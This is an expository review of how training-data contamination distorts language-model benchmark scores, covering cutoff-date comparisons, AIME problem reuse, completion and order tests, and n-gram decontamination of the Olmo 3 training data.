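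Accuracy averaged 2.19 points higher after the cutoff than before it, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. That average covers 16 gaps, one for each model in each subject. All eight models scored higher after the cutoff in physics. In mathematics six did, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.2 points lower and o3-mini 3.5 points lower. Most of the increase came from physics, where the average gap was 3.6 points, compared with 0.8 in mathematics.

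The interval treats the 16 gaps as independent, but the eight models answered the same questions, so a run of easy papers would raise all their scores. Each gap also has a standard error of about 3 points, assuming about 800 questions in a subject, an accuracy near 30% and an even split of questions before and after the cutoff. The study rules out a large general decay on these questions, but not a decay of a few points in any one model.

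*Test of Time* attributes the missing decay to the way the questions were made. If o4-mini changed the material enough, a model trained on the paper could gain nothing from it. To test this, the team made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five terms from each of 400 paper abstracts. Three models scored 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoffs. On abstracts from the RealMath papers, three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower.

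The gaps are in the direction the explanation predicts, but the evidence is weak. The 400 papers give 2,000 blanks, and even if each blank were independent, the standard error of a gap would be about 2 points. Llama 4 Scout also had a small gain under one of the alternative scoring methods. And a model might fill in fewer blanks in a new abstract because its training data lacks recent terminology, even if that data included none of the older abstracts.

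The team also had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the setting, names and test values but keeping the algorithm. A problem about matching parentheses became one about matching square brackets. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop at their cutoffs. Zhang, Dev and colleagues conclude that decay is a fragile signal, but their result also supports the view that the original LiveCodeBench decay came from contamination. If newer problems had needed harder algorithms, the rewritten versions would have needed them too, and the drop should have remained. Instead, it disappeared when the wording changed, much as the gains from leaked MATH solutions did in the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues. The paper gives no significance test for this result, so it is only tentative evidence.

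On multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia, rewriting shrank GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop from 2.65 points to 0.62 and turned GPT-4's drop of 1.04 points into a gain of 2.81. GPT-4o mini still dropped 4.99 points, down from 7.59. A drop on news questions isn't necessarily caused by contamination, because a model can't know about events that happened after its training ended.

### Tracing an answer back to its paper

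The last experiment in *Test of Time* looks inside a model whose training data are public, Ai2's OLMo 2 7B. The team chose 40 arXiv papers from its training data and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one reasoning question from each. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much a given training document affects a given answer. The calculation works out which change to the model's parameters would make the correct answer more likely, and how far training on the document pushes the parameters in that direction. In symbols, the influence of document z is approximately

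I(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the correct answer given the question, and L is the training loss on the document. The matrix G describes how sensitive the model is to parameter changes in different directions, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

The team ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on each answer. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper came first in 77.5% of cases (31 of 40) and in the top three every time. For the reasoning questions, it came first in 17.5% (7 of 40) and in the top three in 25%.

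Rewriting therefore weakened the connection to the source paper without removing it. If the ranking were random, a source paper would come first about once in 10,000 questions, so seven times in 40 is still far above chance. Shared text probably explains part of the difference between the two formats, since a fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract. High influence also doesn't mean the model answered correctly.

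All 40 papers in this analysis were in the training data, so there was no later group to compare them with. The analysis therefore doesn't show a lack of decay on questions from papers known to be in the training data, as *Test of Time* says it does. It does show that a question can draw on a paper in the training data even when its wording hides the connection. *Test of Time* also states plainly that a missing decay doesn't mean a test is uncontaminated.

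### What else can change a score at the cutoff

Zhang and Stadie prove a general version of that warning. Suppose a model scores 60% on questions from both before and after its cutoff. There may be no contamination, or the older questions may be harder for this model and leaked answers may have raised its score on them from 50% to 60%. Without further assumptions, the inflation on the older questions could be anything from zero to the full 60 points, and adding more questions doesn't narrow the range.

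Zhang and Stadie also show the opposite error. They tested five models on prediction-market questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. The models couldn't have seen any of the outcomes, but four of the five did significantly better on the older half of the questions. A model's training data is more informative about the months just after its cutoff than about those a year later. When Zhang and Stadie used the same short period for all five models, the gaps became small and insignificant.

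Outdated knowledge probably matters more for forecasting and medicine than for contest mathematics. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on medical cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set. *LiveMedBench* attributes this to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

The score gap between older and newer questions can change direction with difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents try to rediscover published findings, separates its 40 tasks into three levels. An agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on older easy tasks and 42.1 on newer ones, which looks like contamination. But it scored higher on newer tasks than older ones at the medium level (33.7 against 28.7) and the hard level (20.1 against 12.2). Data quality can also change over time. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) found that its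 methods for picking out a paper's main results did better on recent papers, because it had their full text and could measure their features more accurately.

A wrong cutoff date usually makes the gap smaller. Suppose leaked answers raise a model's score from 60% to 80%, and its training data ran three months past the stated cutoff. If the "after" questions are spread evenly over a year, a quarter of them leaked. The model then scores 65% on the "after" group, which is 5 points too high, and the gap is 15 points instead of 20. Using the model's release date as the cutoff avoids the inflated score, but it puts some unseen questions in the "before" group, which also shrinks the gap. *BenchChecker* (2026), which studies bug-fixing benchmarks, assumes a cutoff three months before release if the developer hasn't published one. This guess could leave leaked questions in the "after" group.

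Even if a question's date is correct, the training data may contain a close variant of it, such as a reworded version of a Codeforces problem published after the cutoff. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) says that to establish that a model was never trained on a test, researchers would need to use material that is new or provably absent from the training data, record exactly where it came from, and remove near-duplicates.

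A comparison with other models, like the one on LiveCodeBench, can separate some of these causes. Zhang and Stadie tested their approach on leaks they had planted. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same ordinary text plus invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The reports included the outcomes for the first copy but not for the second. The first copy's score jumped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff and the second's by 0.012, on a scale based on squared forecasting error. The method detected the leak, but the first copy's jump was about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. One reason was that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the first copy learned to lean toward "no" and did worse on the later questions.

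The result also depends on the comparison models. GPT-5.5 showed no significant jump at its December 2025 cutoff when Zhang and Stadie compared it with models from other companies. They found a significant jump of 0.078 when they instead used forecasts that related OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known.

### How many questions the comparison needs

Even with the right dates and equally hard questions, chance alone produces large gaps on small tests. If a model's true accuracy is p and there are n questions on each side of the cutoff, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

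SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − p)/n )

With 50 questions on each side and 60% accuracy, the standard error of the gap is √(0.0048 + 0.0048) = 0.098, or about 10 points. By the usual 5% standard, a gap is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, about 19 points here. A real gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors for the test to detect it four times out of five.

| Questions on each side | Standard error (points) | Gap that stands out (points) | Gap found four times in five (points) |
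|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.6 | 25 | 35 |
| 50 | 9.8 | 19 | 27 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 10 | 14 |
| 1,500 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5 |

These numbers are large compared with the effects of plausible leaks. In the earlier example of a model with a true accuracy of 60%, leaking every answer raised the score by 20 points. A comparison with 50 questions on each side of the cutoff would miss that gain about four times in ten. Leaking a tenth of the answers added only 2 points, and detecting that gain reliably would take more than 9,000 questions on each side.

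Many published comparisons are small. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared scores on olympiad problems from before and after three models' cutoffs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on the older ones, which the paper calls the strongest sign of contamination among the three. But only 29 problems, a fifth of the set, came from after its cutoff. If the proofs had been marked only right or wrong, the standard error could have been as high as 10 points. Partial marks reduce it somewhat, but the gap is still not strong evidence. All three models did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the results for the European Girls' and Asian Pacific olympiads were mixed or reversed.

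A small gap with a wide interval doesn't show that a benchmark is clean either. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 scored 1.6 points higher on periods it might have seen in training, with an interval from −5.3 to +8.5. The paper adds that this interval covers only the observed difference, since the two groups of periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty. It therefore doesn't use the result to call its benchmark clean.

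Researchers can reduce the noise by subtracting another model's score on the same questions, as in the LiveCodeBench test, which had about 200 problems on each side of the cutoff. They can also wait for more new questions, but by then developers have usually released models with later cutoffs.

### SGAnalog: dates for circuit designs

*SGAnalog* (Li and Ding, 2026) is a recent benchmark that reports the comparison without claiming too much for it. Its analog circuits come from Tiny Tapeout, a program that puts designs from many contributors on shared chips. The designs are in public GitHub repositories, so a model may have trained on them. In the main task, a model is given a drawing of a circuit and has to write its netlist, a text file that lists the components and how they are connected. Software then checks whether the netlist describes the same circuit. The models had no access to the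 web or other tools.

Each design has a commit date, the date on which its author saved that exact version to the repository. Li and Ding compared these dates with the models' stated cutoffs for a fixed set of 66 circuits:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Circuits after cutoff | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 13 | 62.3% | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 13 | 45.3% | 30.8% |
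| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 13 | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 36 | 40.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 38 | 10.7% | 15.8% |

Claude Fable 5 got 33 of the 53 older circuits right and 4 of the 13 newer ones, a drop of more than 31 points with a standard error of about 14. That drop is barely large enough to distinguish from chance, and with so few circuits even the standard error is rough. The other two drops in the first three rows add little support for contamination, because the cutoffs are so close together that all three models have the same 13 circuits in the "after" column. If those 13 happen to be hard, all three models will look contaminated. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, which have many more circuits after their cutoffs, don't do consistently better on the older ones.

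Li and Ding write that their comparison "is not a contamination estimate" and give three reasons. The circuits from before and after the cutoff differ in difficulty. They didn't keep all copies of a circuit on the same side of the cutoff, so a "new" circuit may be a copy of an older one. A commit date applies to only one version of a file, so an earlier version may have been public before the cutoff.

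## Contest mathematics: when a new test contains old problems

The problems in a contest may be older than the contest itself. The AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) has two 15-problem papers each year. Students sat the first 2025 paper on February 6, according to Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I*. Within days, researchers had tested language models on it and posted the scores on a new website, MathArena. *ai did well on the 2025 aime* (2025), a blog post from the following week, noted that the scores were in line with those on the 2024 exam and took this as some reassurance about contamination.

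Around the same time, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher, reported that similar problems had been online for years. On February 9, Rute (2025) asked in *AIME 2025 and data contamination*, a post on a forum for users of the proof language Lean, whether completely new contest problems are possible.

The team behind the website later ran its own search with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that browses the web. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report finding eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online in a similar form, and one of the 30 from that February's HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. They link to the pages, most of which are on question-and-answer sites, but don't say which ones have a correct answer.

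Some of the matches are very close. Problem 1 asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. Written in base b, these numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7, and a question on Quora asks in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. The only such bases above 9 are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. A model that had learned a correct reply to the Quora question would only have to add the two bases.

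Other matches share only a method. Problem 17 is to find the sum of all positive integers n for which n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9). Substituting n = −2 into the product gives 39, so n + 2 must divide 39. Since n is positive, n + 2 is 3, 13 or 39, and the sum is 1 + 11 + 37 = 49. The matching problem on Mathematics Stack Exchange has a simpler pair of expressions and a different answer, but the same substitution solves it. Many people would call learning a method from such a problem ordinary practice.

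Balunović and colleagues argue that contest organizers check their problems for originality, which reduces the risk of reuse. In Rute's thread, Joseph Myers, who served on the selection committee of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), says the committee dropped some problems because they had appeared in journals in the 1930s and 1940s. But he also lists three IMO problems, from 2004, 2007 and 2018, that turned out to be known already. In 1994, Armenia and Australia independently submitted the two halves of the same problem. Myers considers some similarity inevitable, especially at the easier level of the AIME.

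Myers adds that a model that has seen a problem before has no unfair advantage over a contestant who might have seen it too. This argument is reasonable for a competition but less so for a benchmark. As Myers says, few contestants are likely to know a problem that the committee failed to recognize, whereas a model may have trained on the page that contains it.

### How many points a reused problem can add

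Each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, so eight reused problems can add at most 26.7 points. The likely gain is smaller, because a model would solve some of them anyway. For a model with a true accuracy of 60% that recalls half of the leaked answers, the formula for paired answers gives a gain of 8/30 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.053, or about 5 points. This is less than the standard error of a 60% score on 30 problems, which is about 9 points.

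The last column bounds the effect in another way, by giving the range a model could have scored on the other 22 problems. The lower figure is its score if it got as many of the reused problems right as its total allows, and the higher figure is its score if it got as few of them right as possible.

| Model | AIME 2025 score | Average number correct | Possible score on the other 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
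| GPT-5 (high) | 95.0% | 28.5 | 93–100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 49.2% | 14.75 | 31–67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 20.0% | 6 | 0–27% |

Balunović and colleagues say that the reused problems are mostly easy and don't affect the overall results. That is clearly right for GPT-5, but the reused problems could account for the smallest model's whole score. Six of the eight are among the first seven problems on their exam, and AIME problems get harder as they go, so a weak model is most likely to solve these. Solving them doesn't show that the model recalled them, since it might have solved easy problems anyway.

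The bound applies only to models released before the exam. MathArena runs models within hours or days of a contest and marks any model released after it. All twelve models in the paper's main results table came out after AIME 2025. Some may have training cutoffs before the exam, but their release dates don't rule out training on the exam itself, whose problems and answer key are on the web.

### What a new collection rules out

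If a model is older than a contest, its training data can't contain the exam paper, the answer key or any dataset built from them. Its developer also can't have chosen between versions of the model by their scores on that exam, which Balunović and colleagues count as indirect contamination. These are the main ways a whole benchmark leaks at once. The remaining risk is that some of the problems are old. A search gives a rough idea of how many of the AIME 2025 problems are.

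A new collection of old contest problems has much weaker protection against contamination. No developer has tuned a model on the collection itself, but every problem in it may have been online for years with its answer, so leaked answers could account for even a perfect score.

### The order test

A model may have trained on a benchmark's file even if its developer doesn't say so. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, developed a test for this that uses only the probabilities a model gives to text. It relies on a property called exchangeability, which means that the order of the items carries no information. A model that has never seen the file should then have no preference for the published order. The test works as follows:

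1. Divide the items into groups of neighbors, keeping the published order.
2. For each group, calculate the log-probability of the text in that order.
3. Shuffle the group many times and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the published order's log-probability to get the group's difference, s.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the average of s over all groups is above zero.

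Oren and colleagues tried the test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on 20.2 billion tokens, including ten test sets. It detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times and missed the three that appeared once. Detection became reliable at around four copies. They then checked eight benchmarks on several public models and found little evidence of leaked files. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which is borderline after allowing for the number of tests.

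A model can pass this test even if it has seen every item. The log-probability of a sequence of k items is

log p(x₁, …, xₖ) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

Suppose the model was trained on a separate forum page for each problem, and that this raises the log-probability of item i by mᵢ wherever the item stands in the sequence. The published order and every shuffled order then gain the same total, m₁ + … + mₖ, so the difference s doesn't change. A model could therefore have learned the answers to all 30 problems of a contest without assigning their published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues state that their test covers only models trained directly on a word-for-word copy of the test set.

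A positive result also doesn't show that the answers leaked, because a model would learn the same preference from a file that lists only the questions, always in the same order. The test is therefore poorly suited to benchmarks with public questions and withheld solutions, where the dispute is over whether the answers were in the training data. It doesn't suit the AIME either, because the AIME's problems run from easy to hard and so aren't exchangeable.

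### Giving a model part of the question

Partial-question completion can detect problems that a model was trained on separately from the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of a problem and measured how often they reproduced the rest exactly and how often their continuation contained the correct answer.

The task in one MATH-500 problem is to count the integers n > 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, the number of divisors of 24 above 1. Wu and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question word for word, worked through it and answered 7. Given the same words, Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question about divisors.

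The table shows the results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: exact completion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: correct answer | Llama 3.1 8B: exact completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
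| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math is older than AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench, and it completed no problem exactly on either. On MATH-500 it completed 273 of 500 problems, which is very hard to explain unless they were in its training data. The AIME 2024 results are just as suspicious, because the model got four of the 30 problems right when it saw the whole question and four when it saw only the first 40%. Many of its continuations contained coherent reasoning, so Wu and colleagues infer that the training data may have included full solutions as well as questions.

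Minerva Math dates from 2022, yet the model completed almost none of it. An old, public test set isn't necessarily a memorized one.

Llama is a good comparison for completing the text but a poor one for answering the questions. The version in the table correctly answered only 1.6% of the full MATH-500 questions, so its 2.4% on partial questions shows very little. Meta's instruction-tuned version correctly answered 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of the partial ones. Either a model can guess some answers from 60% of the text, or Llama's training data also included some of MATH-500.

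Partial-question completion can show that a model was trained on a text, but it misses semantic duplicates, so a failure to complete a question is weaker evidence than a success. Qwen completed none of the AIME 2025 questions, but it could still have been trained on the Quora version of problem 1, because that page doesn't contain the exam's wording.

### How leaked problems misled studies of reinforcement learning

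In 2025, several research groups reported that Qwen2.5 models improved greatly at mathematics after reinforcement learning with little or no information about the right answers. Some groups found that random or incorrect rewards helped. Wu and colleagues list the gains from TTRL, the majority-voting method, among the results that may be unreliable.

They repeated the experiment with several kinds of reward. One gave each response a 1 or a 0 at random. Another rewarded responses that agreed with a majority answer known to be wrong. Both clearly raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but barely changed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score or lowered it.

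Part of Qwen's gain came from formatting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 72.2% on MATH-500 when given the plain question, but 50.6% when given the question in the chat format used for assistants. Training that only adapted the model to the chat format could add more than 20 points. Researchers who used the lower score as their baseline would mistake this increase for better reasoning.

Wu and colleagues attribute much of the rest to how GRPO limits each update. Once a token's probability has changed by more than 20%, GRPO stops pushing it further in that direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore move between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never stops it from rising. As a result, random rewards tend to make likely tokens even more likely. If a model has memorized an answer, the tokens of that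 answer are already likely, so training on random rewards can make the model more likely to produce it.

To test this on problems that couldn't have leaked, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions. They trained the same Qwen model on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

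Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics. The arithmetic experiment can't fully establish this. Long calculations with decimal answers differ from contest problems in more than their novelty, and they required a different reward that gave partial credit for close answers. The GRPO effect would also help with any answer the model is already confident about, whether it memorized the answer or finds the problem easy. New contest problems of the same difficulty as MATH-500 would have been a better control. The completion results are stronger evidence, and they are enough to show that MATH-500 is a bad test of whether Qwen2.5 has learned to reason.

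### Contamination as a score that doesn't generalize

Researchers can also leave the training data aside and ask whether a high score carries over to similar problems. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, make this their definition of contamination. They call a model contaminated if it scores significantly higher on a benchmark than its score on a similar reference benchmark would predict, relative to other models. The excess is

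δ = S(M) − H(S_ref(M))

where S(M) is model M's score on the benchmark and S_ref(M) is its score on the reference. The function H corrects for difficulty by matching percentiles. If a model would rank at the 70th percentile of a group of reference models on the reference benchmark, H gives the score at the 70th percentile on the original. In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the reference, which corresponds to an expected 37% on the original. It actually scores 72%, so δ is 35 points.

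The choice of reference determines what the test can find. Reworded versions of the same items reveal a model that has memorized the wording. New items of the same kind reveal one that can solve only those particular problems, and a different benchmark for the same skill reveals one that has learned the style of a single test. The team checked the method on models they had deliberately contaminated. It detected 89% of those that had memorized the wording and 98% of those that had memorized particular items, compared with 85% and 71% for the best existing methods.

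By this definition, a model that learned problem 1 from Quora isn't contaminated if it does equally well on new problems of the same kind. This definition suits someone who wants to know whether to trust a score, but a low δ doesn't show that the questions were unseen. The excess also disappears if the reference problems have leaked.

MathArena's comparison of AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 works in much the same way, but uses students instead of reference models. If a model's 2025 score matches that of the top 10% of students, its 2024 score should match that of the top 10% of students that year. Most models did 10% to 20% better on AIME 2024 than this method predicts, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, did nearly 60% better. The February blog post found no such gap, but it compared raw scores and covered only the first of the two 2025 exams. Equal raw scores can hide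 inflation on the older exam if the newer one is easier. Comparing models with students assumes that the same problems are hard for both.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* makes its comparison without this kind of correction. Its dataset, ProofBench, contains model-written proofs for 145 olympiad problems, and experts graded each proof from 0 to 7. The 14.4% gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.01 points on this scale. The model averaged 2.73 on problems from before its cutoff and 1.72 on later ones. The gap was 0.44 points for OpenAI's o3 and 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1.

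The older and newer problems come from different mixes of contests. Gemini's older group includes 36 problems from the Putnam, an American university contest, and its newer group has none. Gemini scored higher on the Putnam than on any other contest, and without it the gap falls to 0.80. Much of the remaining gap comes from the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, where Gemini's average fell from 3.12 to 1.00 on six new problems. Leaving out that contest too reduces the gap to 0.45. On the same six problems, o3 averaged 5.17, compared with 3.71 on earlier years. Neither model could have seen the six problems, so results on so few problems vary a lot for reasons other than contamination.

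### Benchmarks built from obscure contests

Some benchmark builders look for old problems that few people have read. *EEFSUVA* (2025) notes that earlier benchmarks relied heavily on the American and international olympiads. It instead draws on regional, state and national contests in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, which it describes as less widely circulated. Most of these problems ask for proofs, so each contest usually supplied no more than two usable problems.

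Some evidence supports this approach. In MathArena's comparison with students, models' scores were much less inflated on the 2024 HMMT than on the 2024 AIME. Balunović and colleagues think this is probably because HMMT is less prominent. This explanation also fits the training experiments, in which models gained more from leaked answers when there were more copies of them. An obscure problem probably has few copies on the web, so a model is less likely to recall its answer even if the answer was in the training data.

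But a contest that rarely appears in AI benchmarks may still be common in training data. Developers can also collect contest problems in bulk, which gives obscure ones as much weight as famous ones. Wu and colleagues cite NuminaMath, a public collection of 860,000 competition problems with solutions, as one source for the AIME and AMC. *MathNet* (2026) has since gathered olympiads from many countries, including Soviet ones from 1961 to 1991 and Slovenian ones from 2001 to 2023. After its release, developers could add much of this material to a model's training data from a single file.

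Older problems may also resemble problems from better-known contests. In *PRIMES STEP Experience* (2026), the mathematician Tanya Khovanova, an IMO gold medalist, recalls that organizers in different countries used to reuse each other's ideas, because without the internet nobody would notice. An obscure Soviet problem may therefore be a variant of one that is widely available online in English. Khovanova says such reuse is no longer possible, since solutions to interesting new problems appear online within an hour.

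Writing a test in another language doesn't keep it out of training data either. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the order test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model it tested except the base version of Google's Gemma. Some of these results may be false positives. One of the benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage, and a model may assign a higher probability to an order that keeps those questions together even if it wasn't trained on the file. But the base version of Gemma should then have favored that order too, so this can't easily explain all the results.

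Mahdavi et al. (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, instead took recent, dated problems from a contest forum and found that models did worse on newer ones. Myers suggests choosing a set of national and regional contests in advance and testing models on each one as it takes place. These problems would be obscure and, as far as the organizers know, new. However, collecting the results would take most of a year, and the contests vary widely in difficulty.

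Researchers who use older problems can at least give a model the first part of each problem and check whether it can complete the text. They can do this in the original language as well as in English, because a model that learned a problem from a Russian book may be able to finish the Russian text but not a new English translation.

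## Olmo 3: searching an open training corpus for questions and their answers

Ai2 has published the data for every stage of Olmo 3's training, so anyone can search it for a test question and check whether the answer is next to it. Researchers usually can't read a model's training data, which is why they ask the model to finish a partial question instead.

### Matching runs of words

The standard method compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Problem 7 of the school contest might read "How many positive integers n up to 1,000 make n² + n divisible by 12?" Counting each number and symbol as a word, the question has 15 words and so 11 runs of five. If a forum post has the same question but replaces "divisible by 12" with "a multiple of 12", the first 12 words still match, so the post contains eight of the 11 runs, or 73%.

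Whether a search flags the post depends on the run length and the threshold. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) summarizes two early rules. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged any test item that shared a 13-word run with the training data. For PaLM, Google flagged an item if the training data contained at least 70% of its eight-word runs. Both rules miss the forum post, which contains none of the question's three 13-word runs and only five of its 8 eight-word runs (63%). The 1987 version, about products of consecutive integers, shares no run longer than two words with the contest question, so no sensible setting would find it.

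Shorter runs and lower thresholds catch more edited copies, but they also flag more harmless text. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, exempts common phrases such as "a true true b false false c true false d false true", because many unrelated questions have answer options like that. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found that the best threshold varied about five times as much between benchmarks as within them, and recommends checking flagged items by hand. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a recent open model, uses runs of eight tokens and says that its search won't find paraphrased or translated items.

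The Olmo team wrote its own search tool, called decon. As *Olmo 3* describes it, decon samples n-grams from each training document at regular intervals. When one matches a test question, the tool extends the match in both directions until it has met 11 misses. It then calculates

overlap = (weight of the question's n-grams found in the document) / (weight of all the question's n-grams)

Rare n-grams weigh more, so a common opening like "how many positive integers" adds little to the score. For most items, the final score is 75% question overlap and 25% answer overlap. If a document contains 90% of a long question by weight, it scores 0.675 without the answer and 0.925 with it. For reading tests, the passage counts for only 10%. In the team's example, the question is what year the Eiffel Tower was built, and the passage is a short description of the tower. Many ordinary web pages contain such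 a description, so finding one is weak evidence that the test leaked.

### Looking for the answer next to the question

Searching for a question alone doesn't show whether its answer appears with it, and an answer like 333 is too common to search for by itself. The searcher has to find the question first, then open each matching document and look for the answer nearby, in whatever form it takes.

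*Infini-gram mini* did this for 24 benchmarks, but in corpora other than Olmo 3's, including the Pile (a 2020 collection), DCLM-baseline (filtered web text up to 2022) and a Common Crawl snapshot from January 2025. The team cut each question into overlapping 50-character strings and called an item dirty if at least 80% of its strings appeared in the corpus. GPT-4o mini then read a matching passage of about 850 characters for each dirty item and sorted the matches into four groups. Each column heading gives the number of dirty items, summed from the paper's counts for individual benchmarks.

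| What the matching text contains | The Pile (about 350 items) | DCLM-baseline (about 1,700) | January 2025 crawl (about 680) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, with the answer as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58.0% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The paper gives a real example of each:

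- **Answer as in the benchmark.** An MMLU question asks what happens when a company extends its credit period from 30 to 60 days. A website has the same question with the same four options, followed by "Ans: A".
- **Answer in other words.** An OpenbookQA question asks which animal a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on. A research paper about the benchmark turns the question and its answer, a gecko, into a single statement.
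- **No answer.** An ARC-Easy question asks for the best unit for distances between galaxies. A web page lists all four options without marking "light-year" as correct.
- **Unrelated text.** "Where do you buy vegetables?" is a CommonsenseQA question, and also a line in a string of unconnected chat sentences.

For reading tests such as SQuAD, the team searched for the passage instead of the question. SQuAD's answers are phrases from the passage, so any copy of the passage contains the answer, even if nobody posted the question. SQuAD and CoQA, another reading test, account for about 490 of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline. Even if all of these had been wrongly put in the first group, about three quarters of the remaining items would still belong there.

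The "no answer" group also includes questions paired with wrong answers. Most of the dirty GSM8K items in the 2025 crawl come from a dataset that pairs GSM8K questions with deliberately faulty solutions to test whether models can spot errors. GPT-4o mini was also given only 850 characters of text, so it would miss an answer key at the bottom of a long page.

Li and colleagues put the correct answer into the question's blank, or after the question, and searched for the resulting sentence online. Of the 6,310 items they found in Common Crawl across six benchmarks, 87% appeared with their answers. This share is probably too high, because a search that includes the answer is more likely to return pages that include it. A developer can avoid this bias by scoring the question and answer separately. *IronLLM* (2026), on a small model for robots and other devices, flags a document if the combined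 score reaches 0.8 or the answer overlap alone reaches 0.5.

So when a question from a well-known benchmark leaks, its answer usually leaks with it. But nearly all of these benchmarks had public answers, and many of the questions came from websites that already gave the answers. The percentages therefore don't apply to a benchmark whose solutions have never been released.

### The Olmo team's matched training runs

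The Olmo team ran midtraining twice on 100 billion tokens, once with the decontaminated data and once with the original data, to see whether leaked items had raised the model's scores.

Much of the contamination came from existing training datasets, such as Flan and Nemotron, built from benchmarks. Some contained an entire validation or test set with the questions pasted into a template. *Olmo 3* reports that cleaning the data substantially lowered scores on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD and on Minerva, the team's version of MATH.

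Other scores didn't fall after the team removed the leaked items. On 180 LeetCode problems, the model scored close to zero with or without them, much as leaked translations didn't help in languages a model had never learned. A multiple-choice version of SQuAD was so easy that leaked items made no difference. The GSM8K score rose, even though the tool had found the whole benchmark in the data. The report cites an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, who think the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

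The drops measure more than memorization. The team removed data that matched any part of each benchmark, including more than 60,000 DROP training examples, so the model also lost a lot of legitimate training data. The team also did only one run on each version of the data, so small differences could be noise.

The tool also needed several attempts, the first of which failed on SQuAD because of a processing error and on DROP because the questions are so short. It covered only midtraining and the stage after it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* later found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score for the same model, and has since fixed the error. The score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and the paper attributes the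 rise to the copies. That is plausible, but the score had already risen by 10 points in the previous stage, where the researchers found no copies.

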